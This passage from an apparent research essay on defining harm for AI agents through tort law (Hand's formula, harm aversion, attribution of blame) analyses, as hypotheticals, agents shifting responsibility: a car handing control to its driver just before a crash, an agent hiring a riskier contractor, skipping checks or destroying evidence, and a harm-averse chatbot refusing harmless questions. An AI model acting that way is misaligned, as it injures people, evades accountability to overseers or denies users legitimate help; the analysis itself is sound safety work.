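Related work also concentrates on the agent's legal position. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for legal precedents for giving agents duties without personhood and examines whether such agents are technically feasible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies a gap closer to causation: no technical system yet divides liability between agents and the organisations they act for while the agents are working. (Audita, from the previous section, analyses incidents afterwards.)

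An agent that followed every law would still need a definition of harm, because it would often have to choose between lawful actions that hurt people to different degrees.

### Whether the baseline is circular

The procedure measures loss against what a duty required. If the duty is simply to avoid harm, the definition seems circular, because an act is harmful if it leaves someone worse off than the duty required, and the duty forbids harmful acts.

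The circle disappears once we look at how duties are set. A legislature choosing a speed limit compares injured children with uninjured ones and weighs the injuries against the value of faster journeys. That comparison uses an ordinary idea of injury and does not depend on the limit. A court later uses the limit to decide whether one driver's excess speed injured one child. Some duties don't come from harm at all. For example, the shop clerk must hand over the golf clubs because the customer has paid for them.

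Even with this reply, a bad law still gives a bad baseline. In the section on the but-for test, a man driving at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone hit a child who ran out 30 metres ahead. If the limit had been 45 mph and a careful driver would have driven at that speed, the loss compared with the required action would be zero, although the child would be just as badly hurt. Step 4 therefore also compares the outcome with doing nothing. If the man had stayed at home, the child would have been unhurt, so the record shows the full injury under either limit. People who think the limit is too high can use that record to argue for lowering it.

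### Choosing before anyone is hurt

A court works backwards from an injury, but an agent must choose before it knows whether anyone will be hurt, so the legal procedure seems to come too late to guide that choice. Liability can also come too late for the public. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability but concludes that liability after the event is inadequate without regulation in advance.

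Tort law does have a forward-looking part, the standard of care people are supposed to meet when they act. Its simplest version is Learned Hand's formula from the first section, under which a person should take a precaution if its burden B is less than P × L, the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose one car in 1,000 will at some point meet an obstacle that its standard sensor detects only eight seconds ahead, and that hitting the fence costs a driver £500,000. The expected cost is then £500 per car.

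| Design | Chance that the driver escapes injury | Expected injury cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| Fence only | 0% | £500 |
| Warning at eight seconds | 30% | £350 |
| Better sensor, with a warning at twelve seconds | 80% | £100 |

Suppose the software for a warning costs £2 per car and saves £150 in injuries, so a careful manufacturer includes it. The better sensor saves another £250. If the sensor costs £200, a careful manufacturer fits it too, and Bob wins his claim against one that did not. If it costs £300, the only breach is the missing warning, and Bob loses because a warning at eight seconds would probably not have saved him.

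A designer should not copy that last result. In 1,000 such crashes, the warning would have saved 300 drivers from injury, yet no driver could prove that he was one of them. The manufacturer would pay nothing, even though the warning was clearly worth spending £2 on.

Hand's formula gives £1 of injury the same weight as £1 of cost. The harm aversion λ of Richens and colleagues can change that weight. Take fitting the sensor as the default action. Leaving it out saves B and causes an expected harm of P × L, assuming that the sensor never hurts anyone. A harm-averse designer therefore fits the sensor if

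B < (1 + λ) × P × L.

Hand's formula is the case where λ = 0. If λ is 0.5, the £250 counts as £375, and the designer fits even the £300 sensor. (This adds the manufacturer's costs to the drivers' injuries, whereas Richens and colleagues use the utility of one person.)

Telling an agent simply to avoid risk can go wrong, as Richens and colleagues show with an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never chooses the $10 trade. If it is averse enough to risk, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse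 assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and never reduces the expected return.

They also apply their formula to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that gives the greatest average improvement, a slightly lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. The calculation requires a causal model, but can be done before any patient is injured.

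An agent that learned the standard of care from people's judgments might not learn Hand's formula. According to the Institute for Law & AI, research has found that jurors give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness, and that language models do the same. If few rival cars had the better sensor, jurors might excuse a manufacturer for leaving it out, even if it cost only £200.

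The human standard may also be too low for a machine. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Suppose human drivers average 5 crashes per million miles and AI systems average 2. When AI systems drive 20% of the miles, the combined rate is 4.4, so a system with a rate of 2.5 passes. When they drive 95%, the combined rate falls to 2.15 and the same system fails. The test usefully becomes stricter as safer systems spread, but it does not identify what the system should have done differently in a particular crash, so it cannot supply the required action for step 1.

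Checking whether an agent predicts harm correctly is also difficult. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that observers cannot work out, from behaviour alone, how harmful an agent believes its decisions are. In one example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments and must then choose between them for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two internal models fit everything observers have seen. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%, so the AI would choose the first treatment instead of the second. Designers could require an agent to record its norm, its alternatives and its predicted losses before it acts. Auditors could then test the record, though it might not match the calculation that drives the agent's decision.

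### Losses the law does not compensate

Tort law often gives no compensation for purely financial loss, such as the lender's in *Ultramares*, so an agent that counted only losses a court would compensate could wipe out a stranger's savings and record no harm. Tort law also limits claims for emotional distress, and government bodies and officials may have immunity. Few participants at the Institute for Law & AI workshop disputed that liability would deter governments' AI agents less than their human employees.

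The best reply is to use the legal steps but not the law's list of losses. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) does something similar with agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It treats that law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and argues against applying it directly to software. In the four-step procedure, the norm can come from a professional code or a promise, and the utility function can include money and distress. Ramakrishnan's proposal would extend developers' duty of care to cover emotional as well as financial injury, which would close part of the gap in the law itself.

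However, the law deliberately leaves some losses uncompensated. Suppose an agent cuts a shop's prices, which saves customers £12,000 and costs a rival shop £10,000. The rival has no claim, because competition is supposed to work this way. An agent that treated the £10,000 as harm would be reluctant to compete.

The lender's loss is different because courts limit such claims partly to keep one careless report from exposing an accountant to lawsuits from any number of strangers. This may justify restricting lawsuits, but it does not make the lender's loss any smaller, so an agent preparing an audit report should count it. A designer therefore has to find out why the law ignores a type of loss before deciding whether an agent may ignore it too.

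### Letting someone else take the blame

The car could protect its safety record by handing control to Bob one second before the crash. Bob would then be driving when the car hit the fence, and a crude analysis would attribute the crash to him. An agent that minimises only the harm that step 3 attributes to it has a general incentive to shift responsibility in this way.

Suppose an agent can deliver parcels with its own robots or hire a contractor. English and American courts generally do not hold a business liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so the agent's measure of harm excludes injuries the contractor causes. The agent's score falls by 1 for every injury and by a further λ, here 4, for each injury included in the measure.

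| Per 10,000 deliveries | Own robots | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 1 | 3 |
| Injuries attributed to the agent | 1 | 0 |
| Score if the penalty covers attributed injuries | −1 − 4 = −5 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Score if the penalty covers all injuries | −1 − 4 = −5 | −3 − 12 = −15 |

With a penalty on attributed injuries, the agent hires the contractor and three times as many people are hurt, even though the score also counts every injury once. A strong aversion to attributed harm makes the problem worse, since the agent would use its own robots if λ were below 2.

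The law also requires care in hiring a contractor. If the agent knew or should have known about the contractor's record, it was required to use the robots or find someone safer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a similar principle from Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce a person's duty of care. Courts may find this principle hard to enforce. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who leaves a company to a team of AI agents without human oversight, and notes that it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agents do.

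The legal answer also depends on what the agent knows and what evidence survives. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. An agent that minimises attributed harm would likewise gain by never checking the contractor's record, and could gain by destroying evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues address a version of this problem, arguing that an agent that judges legality by predicting a court's decision should not be able to count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

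A safer rule for choosing actions would penalise the larger of two figures, the attributed harm and the harm along all causal paths. In the table, the larger figure for the contractor is 3, so the agent uses its own robots. The attributed figure still matters in cases like Alice's theft from Bob, where counting all paths gives zero harm.

This rule would make an agent more cautious than the law requires. If a chatbot explains how locks work, the harm along all paths includes any burglary a reader later commits, even when only the burglar would be legally responsible. A burglary is so unlikely that the penalty should rarely change the decision, but with a very high λ the chatbot would refuse harmless questions.
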